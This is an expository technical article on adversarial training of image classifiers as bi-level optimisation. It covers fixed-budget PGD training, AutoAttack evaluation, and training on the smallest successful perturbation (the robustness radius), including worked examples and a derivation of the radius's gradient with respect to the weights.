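# Adversarial training as bi-level optimisation over the smallest successful perturbation

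## Background: classifiers, perturbations and fixed-budget adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. An ordinary image classifier can label a photograph correctly but fail on a copy that looks the same to the human eye, because someone has computed which pixels to change slightly and in which direction. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training computes these perturbations as the classifier learns and trains it on the altered inputs.

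In the usual version of adversarial training, the designer fixes a budget, the largest perturbation allowed, and trains the classifier to keep its worst loss within that budget low. A less common version finds the smallest perturbation that causes an error on a given input, then trains the classifier to make that smallest perturbation larger. Both versions nest one optimisation problem inside another, which is called bi-level optimisation. The smallest-perturbation version uses most of the same components as the fixed-budget one.

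### Scores, margins and boundaries

A classifier with $K$ classes is a function that takes an input $x$ and returns $K$ numbers $z_1(x;\theta),\dots,z_K(x;\theta)$, one score (or "logit") per class. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The prediction is the class with the highest score. For an input whose true class is $y$, the logit margin is the true class's score minus the best score among the others:

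$$m(x,y;\theta) = z_y(x;\theta) - \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x;\theta).$$

A positive logit margin $m$ means a correct prediction and a negative one means an error. The inputs where the margin is zero form the decision boundary, where the true class and the highest-scoring other class have equal logits. Papers about attacks tend to flip the sign. For example, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) defines a margin loss equal to $-m$, so an attack succeeds once it pushes the loss above zero.

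The logit margin is a difference of scores and has no fixed relation to distance, so a large logit margin alone does not show that an input is far from the decision boundary. Multiplying every score by ten makes the logit margin ten times larger but changes no predictions, so the boundary stays where it was.

### Measuring a perturbation

A norm measures the size of a perturbation $\delta$. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$, so a small $\ell_\infty$ budget lets every pixel change slightly at the same time.

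The two norms give quite different budgets. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows each number to change by up to about 0.031. If they all change by that much, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

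Every norm has a partner, its dual norm, which measures gradients. Suppose a function has gradient $g$ at $x$, so that a small perturbation changes its value by roughly $g^\top\delta$. The most that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can achieve is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} g^\top\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The dual of $\ell_2$ is $\ell_2$ itself, and the best perturbation points along the gradient. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values, and the best perturbation moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives this from Hölder's inequality and notes that the same duality gives the distance to a flat boundary. For a two-class linear classifier with score $w^\top x+b$, that distance is $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|_q$.

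A made-up example shows how much the choice of norm matters. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, each equal to plus or minus 0.01, and gives an input a score of 1. The input's $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary is about 1.8, well beyond a budget of 0.5. Its $\ell_\infty$ distance is about 0.033, barely beyond a budget of 8/255. Each weight is small, but an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can shift every input coordinate by the full budget in the direction that lowers the score.

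### Training against a fixed budget

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$ that increases the loss $L$ most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss, averaged over the data. $L$ is normally the cross-entropy loss, $L=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is small when the true class's score $z_y$ is much higher than the others. The loss is at least $\log 2\approx 0.69$ whenever the classifier is wrong, so if the true inner maximum for an input is below $\log 2$, no perturbation within the budget can change its prediction. This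 guarantee requires the true maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for deep networks at scale.

Training therefore approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which for a maximisation really means ascent. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of examples and start each perturbation at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move the perturbation a short way uphill. For $\ell_\infty$ this means adding a fixed step times the sign of the gradient.
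3. Project the result back into the allowed set. For $\ell_\infty$ this means clipping each coordinate to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and then clipping the altered image to valid pixel values.
4. Repeat the ascent and the projection several times, then hold the perturbation still and take an ordinary gradient step on the weights: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$, averaged over the batch.

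On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven ascent steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Each weight update therefore requires about eight forward and backward passes, compared with one in normal training.

Seven steps of PGD are a local search on a loss function with many peaks, so they could miss the highest one. The same paper reports restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five example images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods rarely miss a perturbation with much higher loss, although it cannot rule out an isolated higher peak.

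They also found that training with a single-step inner search did not protect a network against PGD. A wide network trained against the fast gradient sign method, which takes one full-budget step along the sign of the gradient, scored 95.1% on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by that method but 0.0% on images perturbed by PGD. With PGD training, the same architecture scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, whereas normal training gave 95.2% and 3.5%.

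### Why the weight update can hold the perturbation still

The weight step above appears to ignore that the worst perturbation $\delta^*$ depends on the weights, so changing the weights should move it. By the chain rule, the derivative of the worst-case loss has a direct term, for the change in loss with the perturbation held fixed, and a response term, for the change in loss caused by the perturbation moving. PGD training computes only the direct term.

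Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum, explains why this is legitimate. At the summit of a hill, a small sidestep barely changes one's altitude. In the same way $\delta^*$ is already the most damaging perturbation allowed, so shifting it slightly to another allowed position changes the loss by nothing to first order. If $\delta^*$ lies inside the budget, the loss is flat there. If it lies on the edge, the loss may still slope upwards, but only towards the outside, where the perturbation cannot go. When there is a single maximiser, then,

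$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

The argument assumes that the set of allowed perturbations does not depend on the weights. This is true of a ball of fixed size, but not of a constraint written in terms of the network's own scores.

Real training breaks the theorem's conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that common network units make the loss non-smooth, and that PGD finds only approximate, local maxima. They argue that training will almost never land on the non-smooth points, and that a local maximum is the global maximum within some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against perturbations in that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact, and relies instead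 on good empirical results. Liang and colleagues, however, warn that a substantially suboptimal inner solution can give a misleading weight update, and that practitioners routinely stop the inner search early.

Even when the inner maximisation is solved exactly, a gradient step can raise the worst-case loss if several perturbations tie for the maximum. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample to a corollary of Mądry and colleagues, which states that stepping against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. To see how this can happen, suppose two perturbations tie for worst, and their losses have weight gradients $(1,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. A small step of $-\eta(1,1)$ lowers the first loss by $2\eta$ but raises the second by $\eta$, so the maximum goes up. A step of $-\eta(0,1)$ would have lowered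 both.

Latorre and colleagues built a method that looks for a direction of the latter kind, and report that robustness on CIFAR-10 rises faster early in training. They also report that plain PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components. Since, by their account, current theory cannot explain this, the case for the usual weight update is mostly empirical.

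### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack at a stated budget. Ideally, it would account for every allowed perturbation, but computing that is NP-hard even for single-layer networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). In practice, researchers run a particular attack and measure the share of inputs still labelled correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

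*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many of PGD's failures to measure robustness accurately to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. A network with very large scores assigns its prediction a probability so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. For one published defence, dividing all the scores by a constant made the robustness estimate much more accurate without changing any prediction.

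Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs where the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from the logit margin divided by another gap between logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. They tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models.

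RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, with budgets of 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) and 0.5 ($\ell_2$) on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) on the much larger ImageNet. In an early snapshot of the leaderboard, the top model for CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ was from March 2021 and had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Bunzel (2026) lists more recent results in *VanillaBench*, where the best entry reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images.

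Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained ones. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The clean accuracy of the 98 models in that same CIFAR-10 category averages 12 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points below that of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. The 7.6-point gap is the fairer estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, though more than half of the architecture matches behind it are approximate.

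### Min-max as a special bi-level problem

A bi-level problem has an upper level, whose variable $u$ one wants to choose well, and a lower level, whose solution $v^*$ depends on $u$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, give the generic form:

$$\min_{u} f\big(u,v^*(u)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^*(u)=\arg\min_{v} g(v,u).$$

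In adversarial training, $u$ is the weights and $v$ is the perturbation. If the lower-level objective is the negative of the upper-level objective, $g=-f$, the problem becomes the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues.

The two objectives need not be opposites, and there is reason to doubt that they should be. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two rivals 0.30 each, while another gives the true class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55. The first has the higher cross-entropy (0.92 against 0.80), so an attack that maximises the loss selects it, although only the second makes the classifier wrong. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora separate the two objectives by having the lower level maximise a lower bound on the classification error. This lets them prove that the inner PGD attack converges for two-layer networks.

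The freedom has a price. Once the objectives differ, the response term generally no longer vanishes, and the gradient for the weights is

$$\frac{df}{du}=\nabla_u f+\Big(\frac{dv^*}{du}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_v f.$$

The factor $dv^*/du$, called the response derivative or implicit gradient, describes how the lower-level solution changes when the weights change. Calculating it for a deep network can require a lot of computation.

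### One budget for every example

Fixed-budget training uses the same value of $\epsilon$ for every example, whichever attack objective is chosen. Croce and colleagues describe the customary values as small enough that the true label should stay the same for every typical input. The budget needs an upper limit because, as Mądry and colleagues observe, an attack that can move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could then do better than guess. But a budget that preserves the true label across a whole dataset has to suit the images whose labels are easiest to change, so it may be smaller than necessary for the rest.

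Too large a budget can make training fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting one class for every input, though the same networks learned well from clean data. Too small a budget can leave the network less robust than it could be, because once an example is safe throughout its ball, training does little to move the boundary further away. Their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was robust to perturbations up to the training budget of 0.3, but its accuracy fell sharply just above that.

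Evaluation at a single budget hides the same variation. At a budget of 8/255, two inputs count equally as robust even if the nearest error is at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.032 for one and 0.2 for the other. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that robust accuracy at a preset budget is often a bad measure, and that each input's distance to its nearest error is more informative.

How much training would gain from individual budgets is less clear. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Alignment* that varying the perturbation size for training samples near the decision boundary hardly affects robustness. If that holds generally, a uniform budget is wasteful for those samples, but fitting the budget to them will not improve robustness much. Any benefit would have to be in clean accuracy or come from samples further from the boundary. A more radical option is to remove the prescribed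 distance from the training problem. The lower level then finds the smallest successful perturbation for each input, and the upper level trains the weights to make that perturbation larger.

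## The training problem written with the robustness radius

For an input $x$ with true class $y$, the lower level looks for the smallest perturbation that brings the logit margin down to zero or below:

$$r(x,y;\theta)=\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(x+\delta,y;\theta)\le 0,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

The minimum $r$ is the robustness radius, and the smallest perturbation $\delta^*$ moves $x$ to the nearest boundary point, $x+\delta^*$. The second condition keeps all $n$ pixel values valid. If the classifier already gets $x$ wrong, $\delta=0$ satisfies the constraint and the radius is zero. If no valid image changes the prediction, the radius is infinite by convention.

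The upper level chooses the weights to minimise the average of a cost $\varphi$ that falls as the radius grows:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\varphi\big(r(x,y;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

For example, setting $\varphi(r)=-r$ maximises the mean radius. Liang and colleagues call the lower-level problem the min-radius form, and they call the problem PGD is applied to the max-loss form. They mention in a footnote that one can train on the min-radius form through bi-level optimisation.

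The max-loss form and the radius form are closely related. The lowest logit margin that any perturbation within a budget $\epsilon$ can produce cannot rise as $\epsilon$ grows, and the radius is the budget at which this margin first reaches zero. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) prove this correspondence for continuous losses. One could therefore find the radius by running a perfect max-loss solver, with the negative logit margin as its loss, at one budget after another.

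### The weights inside the constraint

In the radius problem, the allowed perturbations are those that make the current network misclassify the input, so the set changes with every weight update, whereas min-max training uses a fixed ball. For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number $x$ and is correct when $x$ is below a threshold $\theta$. The smallest successful perturbation of $x$ is then $\theta-x$. If training raises the threshold, that perturbation no longer causes an error and drops out of the allowed set.

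The two levels still have opposite objectives, as in the min-max problem. The lower level minimises the perturbation's size, and the upper level increases that minimum. Only the constraint is different, but Ding and colleagues point out that this difference rules out a simple application of Danskin's theorem.

The direct and response terms of the gradient swap roles. The upper-level cost, $\varphi(\|\delta^*\|)$, depends on the weights only through $\delta^*$, so the direct term is zero and the whole gradient comes from the response term. Differentiating the perturbation's size with respect to the weights while holding the perturbation fixed would therefore give no update.

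For a misclassified input, the smallest successful perturbation is zero and normally stays zero after a small weight update, so the radius provides no gradient for training. Ding and colleagues train on these inputs with an ordinary classification loss instead.

### From spam filters to image classifiers

Training against an adversary's best response predates deep learning. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied areas such as spam detection, where an adversary alters data to evade the classifier. The usual remedy was to rebuild the classifier by hand each time it stopped working. The paper instead treated classification as a game and computed a classifier that is optimal given the adversary's optimal strategy. In the paper's spam experiments, this classifier could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way.

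Research on evading spam filters also produced a close equivalent of the radius, called the minimal adversarial cost. This is the lowest cost to the spammer of any message the filter lets through. If the cost is the distance from the message the spammer wanted to send, it is a robustness radius.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the order of moves explicit. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. Here the leader is the learner and the follower is whoever generates the test data, such as a spammer who takes the filter into account. Finding the equilibrium is a bi-level optimisation problem. The model suits an attacker who fully knows the classifier, which is usually a pessimistic assumption, since email providers do not publish their filters in detail.

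For deep image classifiers, researchers studied the minimal perturbation before the fixed perturbation budget. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the perturbation of smallest $\ell_2$ norm that makes a network assign a chosen label to an image while keeping all pixels valid. The robustness radius of a correctly classified input is the smallest of these norms over the $K-1$ wrong labels. They could not find the minimal perturbation exactly, so they used the L-BFGS optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the chosen label, and searched for a suitable weight. This method would be exact if the loss were convex in the input, but for neural networks it gives only an approximation.

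*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) says that training on such perturbations could regularise a model but was impractical at the time, because each example needed a slow constrained optimisation in the inner loop. The paper introduced the fast gradient sign method as an alternative that needs less computation.

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) returned to the minimal distance and called it pointwise robustness. They defined it as the distance at which the prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A classifier can therefore have high pointwise robustness on an input it misclassifies, even though its robustness radius there is zero.

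They also fine-tuned networks on adversarial examples from two solvers, L-BFGS and their own linear program, which restricts the search to the region around the input where the network is linear. The network fine-tuned with L-BFGS looked more robust than the original when they measured it with L-BFGS, but not when they used the more accurate linear program. Any method that trains on the radius could have the same problem, because a solver that returns some successful perturbation can overestimate the radius but never underestimate it. The upper level can therefore raise the estimate by making the search harder, without moving the boundary.

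Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) write in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* that robust models can be designed by solving a bi-level problem, but that solution approaches "remain to be investigated", although Ding and colleagues had proposed one in 2018. The survey formulates the untargeted attack alone as a bi-level problem, because the predicted class is the solution of a maximisation over scores. Training against this attack would then have three levels. The condition $m\le 0$ avoids the innermost level by comparing the scores directly.

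### The area under the robust-accuracy curve

An input withstands every perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$ exactly when its radius is larger than $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy at a budget, if the attack is perfect, is therefore the share of radii above that budget:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)=\Pr\big[r(x,y;\theta)>\epsilon\big].$$

Plotted against $\epsilon$, this curve starts at the clean accuracy and can only go down. The area under it is the mean radius. To see why, give an input one point for every budget it withstands. An input of radius $r$ collects points from budget 0 up to budget $r$, so its total is $r$. Averaging over inputs gives the mean radius on one side and the area under the curve on the other:

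$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\int_0^\infty \mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r,d_{\max})\big]=\int_0^{d_{\max}}\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon.$$

Dividing the second identity by its cap $d_{\max}$ gives the average robust accuracy over all budgets from zero to $d_{\max}$. Ding and colleagues estimate a similar quantity by averaging a model's robust accuracy over eight $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 4/255 to 32/255.

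Suppose two models each classify four images, and their radii, in units of 1/255, are 9, 9, 9 and 0 for model A and 16, 16, 7 and 7 for model B. At the usual budget of 8, A has a robust accuracy of 75% and B has 50%. But A is ahead only for budgets from 7 up to 9. Its curve of robust accuracy against budget is at 75% below 9 and then drops to zero, while B's is at 100% below 7 and at 50% from there to 16. The area under the curve is $0.75\times 9=6.75$ for A and $7+0.5\times 9=11.5$ for B.

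Bastani and colleagues summarise the same distribution with two numbers. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose pointwise robustness is at most $\epsilon$, and adversarial severity is the mean pointwise robustness of those inputs alone. Severity would make a poor training objective by itself because it can get worse when an input becomes more robust. Suppose the budget $\epsilon$ is 8 and two inputs fall within it, at distances 3 and 7. If training moves the second to 9, that input no longer counts towards the average, and severity falls from 5 to 3, which counts as worse. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses "adversarial severity" for the mean distance over all inputs, which needs no budget and does not have this problem.

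Frequency $F$ and severity $S$, both computed from robustness radii, combine into a sensible objective. The mean radius capped at $\epsilon$ is $(1-F)\,\epsilon+F S$. For model B at a budget of 8, half the radii are within the budget and that half averages 7, so the capped mean is $0.5\times 8+0.5\times 7=7.5$.

### Choosing the upper-level objective

The area identity extends to any reasonably smooth cost:

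$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(r)\big]=\varphi(0)-\int_0^\infty\big(-\varphi'(\epsilon)\big)\,\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon.$$

Choosing $\varphi$ therefore means choosing how much weight to give robust accuracy at each budget. The mean radius weights all budgets equally. A cap gives equal weight to budgets up to $d_{\max}$ and none beyond it. A convex decreasing $\varphi$, such as $e^{-r/4}$, gives the most weight to the smallest budgets and gradually less to larger ones. Robust accuracy at 8/255 puts all the weight on that one budget.

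The smallest radius in the training set is the budget up to which robust accuracy on that set stays at 100%. It does not fit this formula because it is not an average.

The table compares these objectives on models A and B and on a third made-up model, C, whose radii are 40, 0, 0 and 0. Radii are in units of 1/255. Lower is better for the convex cost, and higher is better in the other columns.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 8 | Mean radius | Mean capped at 8 | Mean of $e^{-r/4}$ | Smallest radius |
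|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 6.75 | 6 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 11.5 | 7.5 | 0.10 | 7 |
| C | 25% | 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |

B beats A on every measure except robust accuracy at 8. The weakness of the plain mean is that an extra unit of radius counts the same wherever it occurs, so one very large radius can make up for several errors. The plain mean therefore ranks model C above A, although C gets three of its four images wrong.

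The cap takes away most of C's advantage. Maximising the capped mean is the same as minimising the mean of $\max(0,\,d_{\max}-r)$, a hinge loss that is zero once an example reaches the cap. Ding and colleagues' Max-Margin Adversarial training uses this loss for correctly classified examples. Below the cap, raising one example's radius from 1 to 2 reduces the loss as much as raising another's from 6 to 7.

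A strictly convex cost gives more weight to the more vulnerable example. With $e^{-r/4}$, a small increase in radius lowers the cost about nine and a half times as much at $r = 7$ as at $r = 16$. Dynamics-Aware Robust Training uses an exponential cost for this reason. This is risky because the examples with the smallest radii may include ambiguous or mislabelled images whose radius ought to be small.

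Maximising the smallest radius is the extreme form of this preference. A single example determines the objective, and one incorrect label in a training set of 50,000 images can keep it at zero. The objective is also the same for A and C, because each has at least one error. Ding and colleagues note that their gradient calculation would also apply to the smallest radius, but leave that experiment to future work.

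### Linear classifiers and the support vector machine

For linear classifiers the smallest-radius objective is an old and well-understood one. Take two classes, labelled $y=\pm1$, and a score $w^\top x+b$. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, a correctly classified input has radius $y(w^\top x+b)/\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. Rescaling $w$ and $b$ together changes no radius, so one can set the smallest value of $y_i(w^\top x_i+b)$ in the training set to 1. The smallest radius is then $1/\|w\|_*$, and maximising it means solving

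$$\min_{w,b}\;\|w\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

With the $\ell_2$ norm this is the hard-margin support vector machine, the standard method for placing a linear boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations the same argument leads to minimising the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. The bi-level problem reduces to a single minimisation with linear constraints because a linear classifier's radius has a closed form.

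Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, state the smallest-radius objective for any family of classifiers. Borrowing a definition from robust optimisation, they call a classifier maximally robust if it achieves the largest $\epsilon$ for which every training point remains correctly classified under every perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$. The objective has a solution only if some classifier in the family classifies the whole training set correctly, which they consider a minor restriction for large networks.

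They also show that min-max training can miss the maximally robust classifier even with the right $\epsilon$, because it averages the loss over examples. For instance, let one model have a worst-case logit margin of 0.1 on each of ten examples. Another has a margin of 5 on nine of them and $-1$ on the tenth. The average logistic loss is 0.64 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so min-max training prefers the model that makes an error. (The argument requires that training cannot drive the loss to zero simply by scaling up the scores.)

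Training a linear model to be robust may not require an adversary. Faghri and colleagues prove that, on separable data and with an exponential loss, ordinary gradient descent converges in direction to the maximally robust linear classifier for $\ell_2$ perturbations. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, does the same for $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_2$ result extends to fully connected networks of several linear layers, but there is no comparable guarantee, and no formula for the radius, for deep networks with nonlinear units.

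The linear case also shows that maximising the mean radius can give a very different classifier from maximising the smallest radius. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with one example of a "low" class at 0 and two of a "high" class at 2 and 10, and the classifier is a threshold $t$. While $t$ is between 0 and 2, the radii are $t$, $2-t$ and $10-t$. The support vector machine gives $t=1$, where the radii are 1, 1 and 9. The sum of the radii is $12-t$, so the mean grows as the threshold moves left. Once the threshold passes 0, the "low" example is misclassified and has radius zero, while the other two radii can grow without limit. The mean therefore has no maximum, and training on it would push the classifier towards labelling every input "high".

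Min-max training has a similar limit. Faghri and colleagues observe that when $\epsilon$ is large enough, the min-max solution is a classifier that always predicts the most frequent label.

### Changes that alter the true label

The runaway threshold is an extreme case of a general problem with maximising the radius. Some perturbations change what an image shows. If someone closes the open loops of a handwritten 3, it becomes an 8, and a good classifier should change its answer. A classifier that still predicts 3 has a larger radius at the original image, but only because it is wrong about the altered one. Researchers call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example when its true label has changed but the classifier's prediction has not.

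Let $s(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different true label. A classifier with $r(x)>s(x)$ misclassifies that nearest input. A classifier that was right everywhere would have $r(x)=s(x)$, so a larger radius is an improvement only up to $s(x)$. Increasing $r(x)$ raises the uncapped mean by the same amount above $s(x)$ as below it.

Training data limits the radii to some extent. If two examples of different classes are a distance $D$ apart and the classifier gets both right, their radii cannot add up to more than $D$. Otherwise some input between them would lie inside both balls and need two different predictions. But this protects only against label changes in the direction of other training examples, and only while the classifier gets both examples right. In the threshold example, the two radii between 0 and 2 sum to exactly 2 until the classifier misclassifies the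 "low" example, after which the limit no longer applies.

The usual reply to the objection is to cap the radius. If $d_{\max}$ is below $s(x)$ for every example, the objective does not reward the model for ignoring a change in the true label. Bastani and colleagues reason similarly when they disregard adversarial examples beyond a threshold, because they consider the degree of robustness irrelevant there. They set the threshold at 20/255 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

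How well the cap works depends on its size. In the threshold example, a cap of 1 gives the same answer as the support vector machine, because $t=1$ is the only threshold at which all three examples reach the cap. With a cap of 3, the capped radii sum to 5 at any threshold between 0 and 2, but at $t=-1$ they are 0, 3 and 3, which sum to 6, so maximising the sum misclassifies the "low" example. This happens when the cap exceeds 2, the distance between the nearest examples of opposite classes. A separate classification loss on errors, as in Ding and colleagues' method, counteracts this if its weight is large enough.

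An exponential loss is sensitive to its scale in the same way that a capped loss is sensitive to its cap. For these three examples, $e^{-r}$ gives a total loss of about 0.74 at $t=1$ and approaches 1 as the threshold moves far to the left, so the correct classifier has the lower loss. With $e^{-r/4}$, the totals are 1.66 and 1, so the constant classifier has the lower loss.

The designer must therefore still choose a distance, and $s(x)$ is unknown for real images and varies between them. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that common budgets allow visible changes, contrary to what researchers had assumed, and a cap can be wrong in the same way. Unlike a fixed budget, though, a cap counts partial robustness. An example that can reach a radius of only 5 still adds 5 to the capped total under a cap of 8, but it adds nothing to robust accuracy at a budget of 8.

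## How the radius changes when the weights change

Gradient descent on any of these objectives requires the derivative of the radius with respect to every weight. A deep network's radius has no explicit formula, so its derivative might seem out of reach too. But anyone who has found the nearest boundary point, $\hat x=x+\delta^*$, can calculate the derivative from two ordinary gradients at that point. For a correctly classified input and perturbations measured in the $\ell_p$ norm,

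$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x,y;\theta)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(\hat x,y;\theta)}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x,y;\theta)\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The numerator measures how a change in the weights raises the logit margin at the nearest boundary point, where the margin is currently zero. The denominator is the rate at which the margin falls per unit of distance in the direction where it falls fastest. If a weight update raises the margin at $\hat x$ by 0.1, and the margin falls by 5 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move 0.02 further to bring the margin back to zero.

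### Derivation

If we ignore the limits on pixel values for now, the Lagrangian of the lower-level problem is $\|\delta\|_p+\lambda\,m(x+\delta,y;\theta)$, where the multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ penalises violations of the constraint. We write $g$ for the input-gradient $\nabla_x m(\hat x,y;\theta)$.

1. At the smallest successful perturbation, the Lagrangian's derivative with respect to $\delta$ is zero, so $\nabla\|\delta^*\|_p=-\lambda g$. In the $\ell_2$ case this means that $\delta^*$ points straight down the slope of the logit margin, at a right angle to the boundary.
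2. The gradient of a norm has dual norm 1. For $\ell_2$ it is the unit vector $\delta^*/\|\delta^*\|_2$. Taking the dual norm of both sides of step 1 gives $1=\lambda\|g\|_q$, and therefore $\lambda=1/\|g\|_q$.
3. When the weights change by a small amount $d\theta$, the nearest point moves by some $d\delta^*$ but stays on the boundary. The logit margin there is zero before and after, so $g\cdot d\delta^*+\nabla_\theta m\cdot d\theta=0$.
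4. By the chain rule, the radius changes by $dr=\nabla\|\delta^*\|_p\cdot d\delta^*$. Step 1 turns this into $-\lambda\,g\cdot d\delta^*$, and step 3 turns that into $\lambda\,\nabla_\theta m\cdot d\theta$. Substituting $\lambda=1/\|g\|_q$ gives the formula.

The multiplier $\lambda$ converts a change in logit margin into a change in distance. Differentiating the Lagrangian with respect to the weights, with $\delta^*$ and $\lambda$ held fixed, gives the same result. Danskin's theorem is the analogous result for problems whose constraints do not depend on the weights, where one differentiates the objective with the solution held fixed.

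For a loss $\varphi$ on the radius $r$, the gradient with respect to the weights is $\varphi'(r)\,\nabla_\theta r$. If $\varphi$ is a hinge loss with a cap on the radius, the gradient is $-\nabla_\theta r$ below the cap and zero above it.

Limits on pixel values change only the divisor. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a pixel already at 0 or 1 may be unable to move further in the harmful direction, and the divisor then sums $|g_i|$ over only the pixels that can still move that way. The difference could be large for MNIST, where most background pixels are exactly 0.

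### A linear example

For a two-class linear classifier with logit margin $w^\top x+b$, where $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$, the input $x=(3,4)$ has a margin of $9+16-5=20$. Since $\|w\|_2=5$, the $\ell_2$ radius is $20/5=4$. The nearest boundary point is $(0.6,0.8)$, which lies 4 units from $x$ in the direction $-(0.6,0.8)$.

At that point, the gradient of the logit margin with respect to $w$ is $(0.6,0.8)$, because the derivative of $w^\top x$ with respect to $w$ is the input $x$. The margin's derivative with respect to $b$ is 1. Dividing both by 5 gives the gradient of the radius, which is $(0.12,0.16)$ in $w$ and $0.2$ in $b$.

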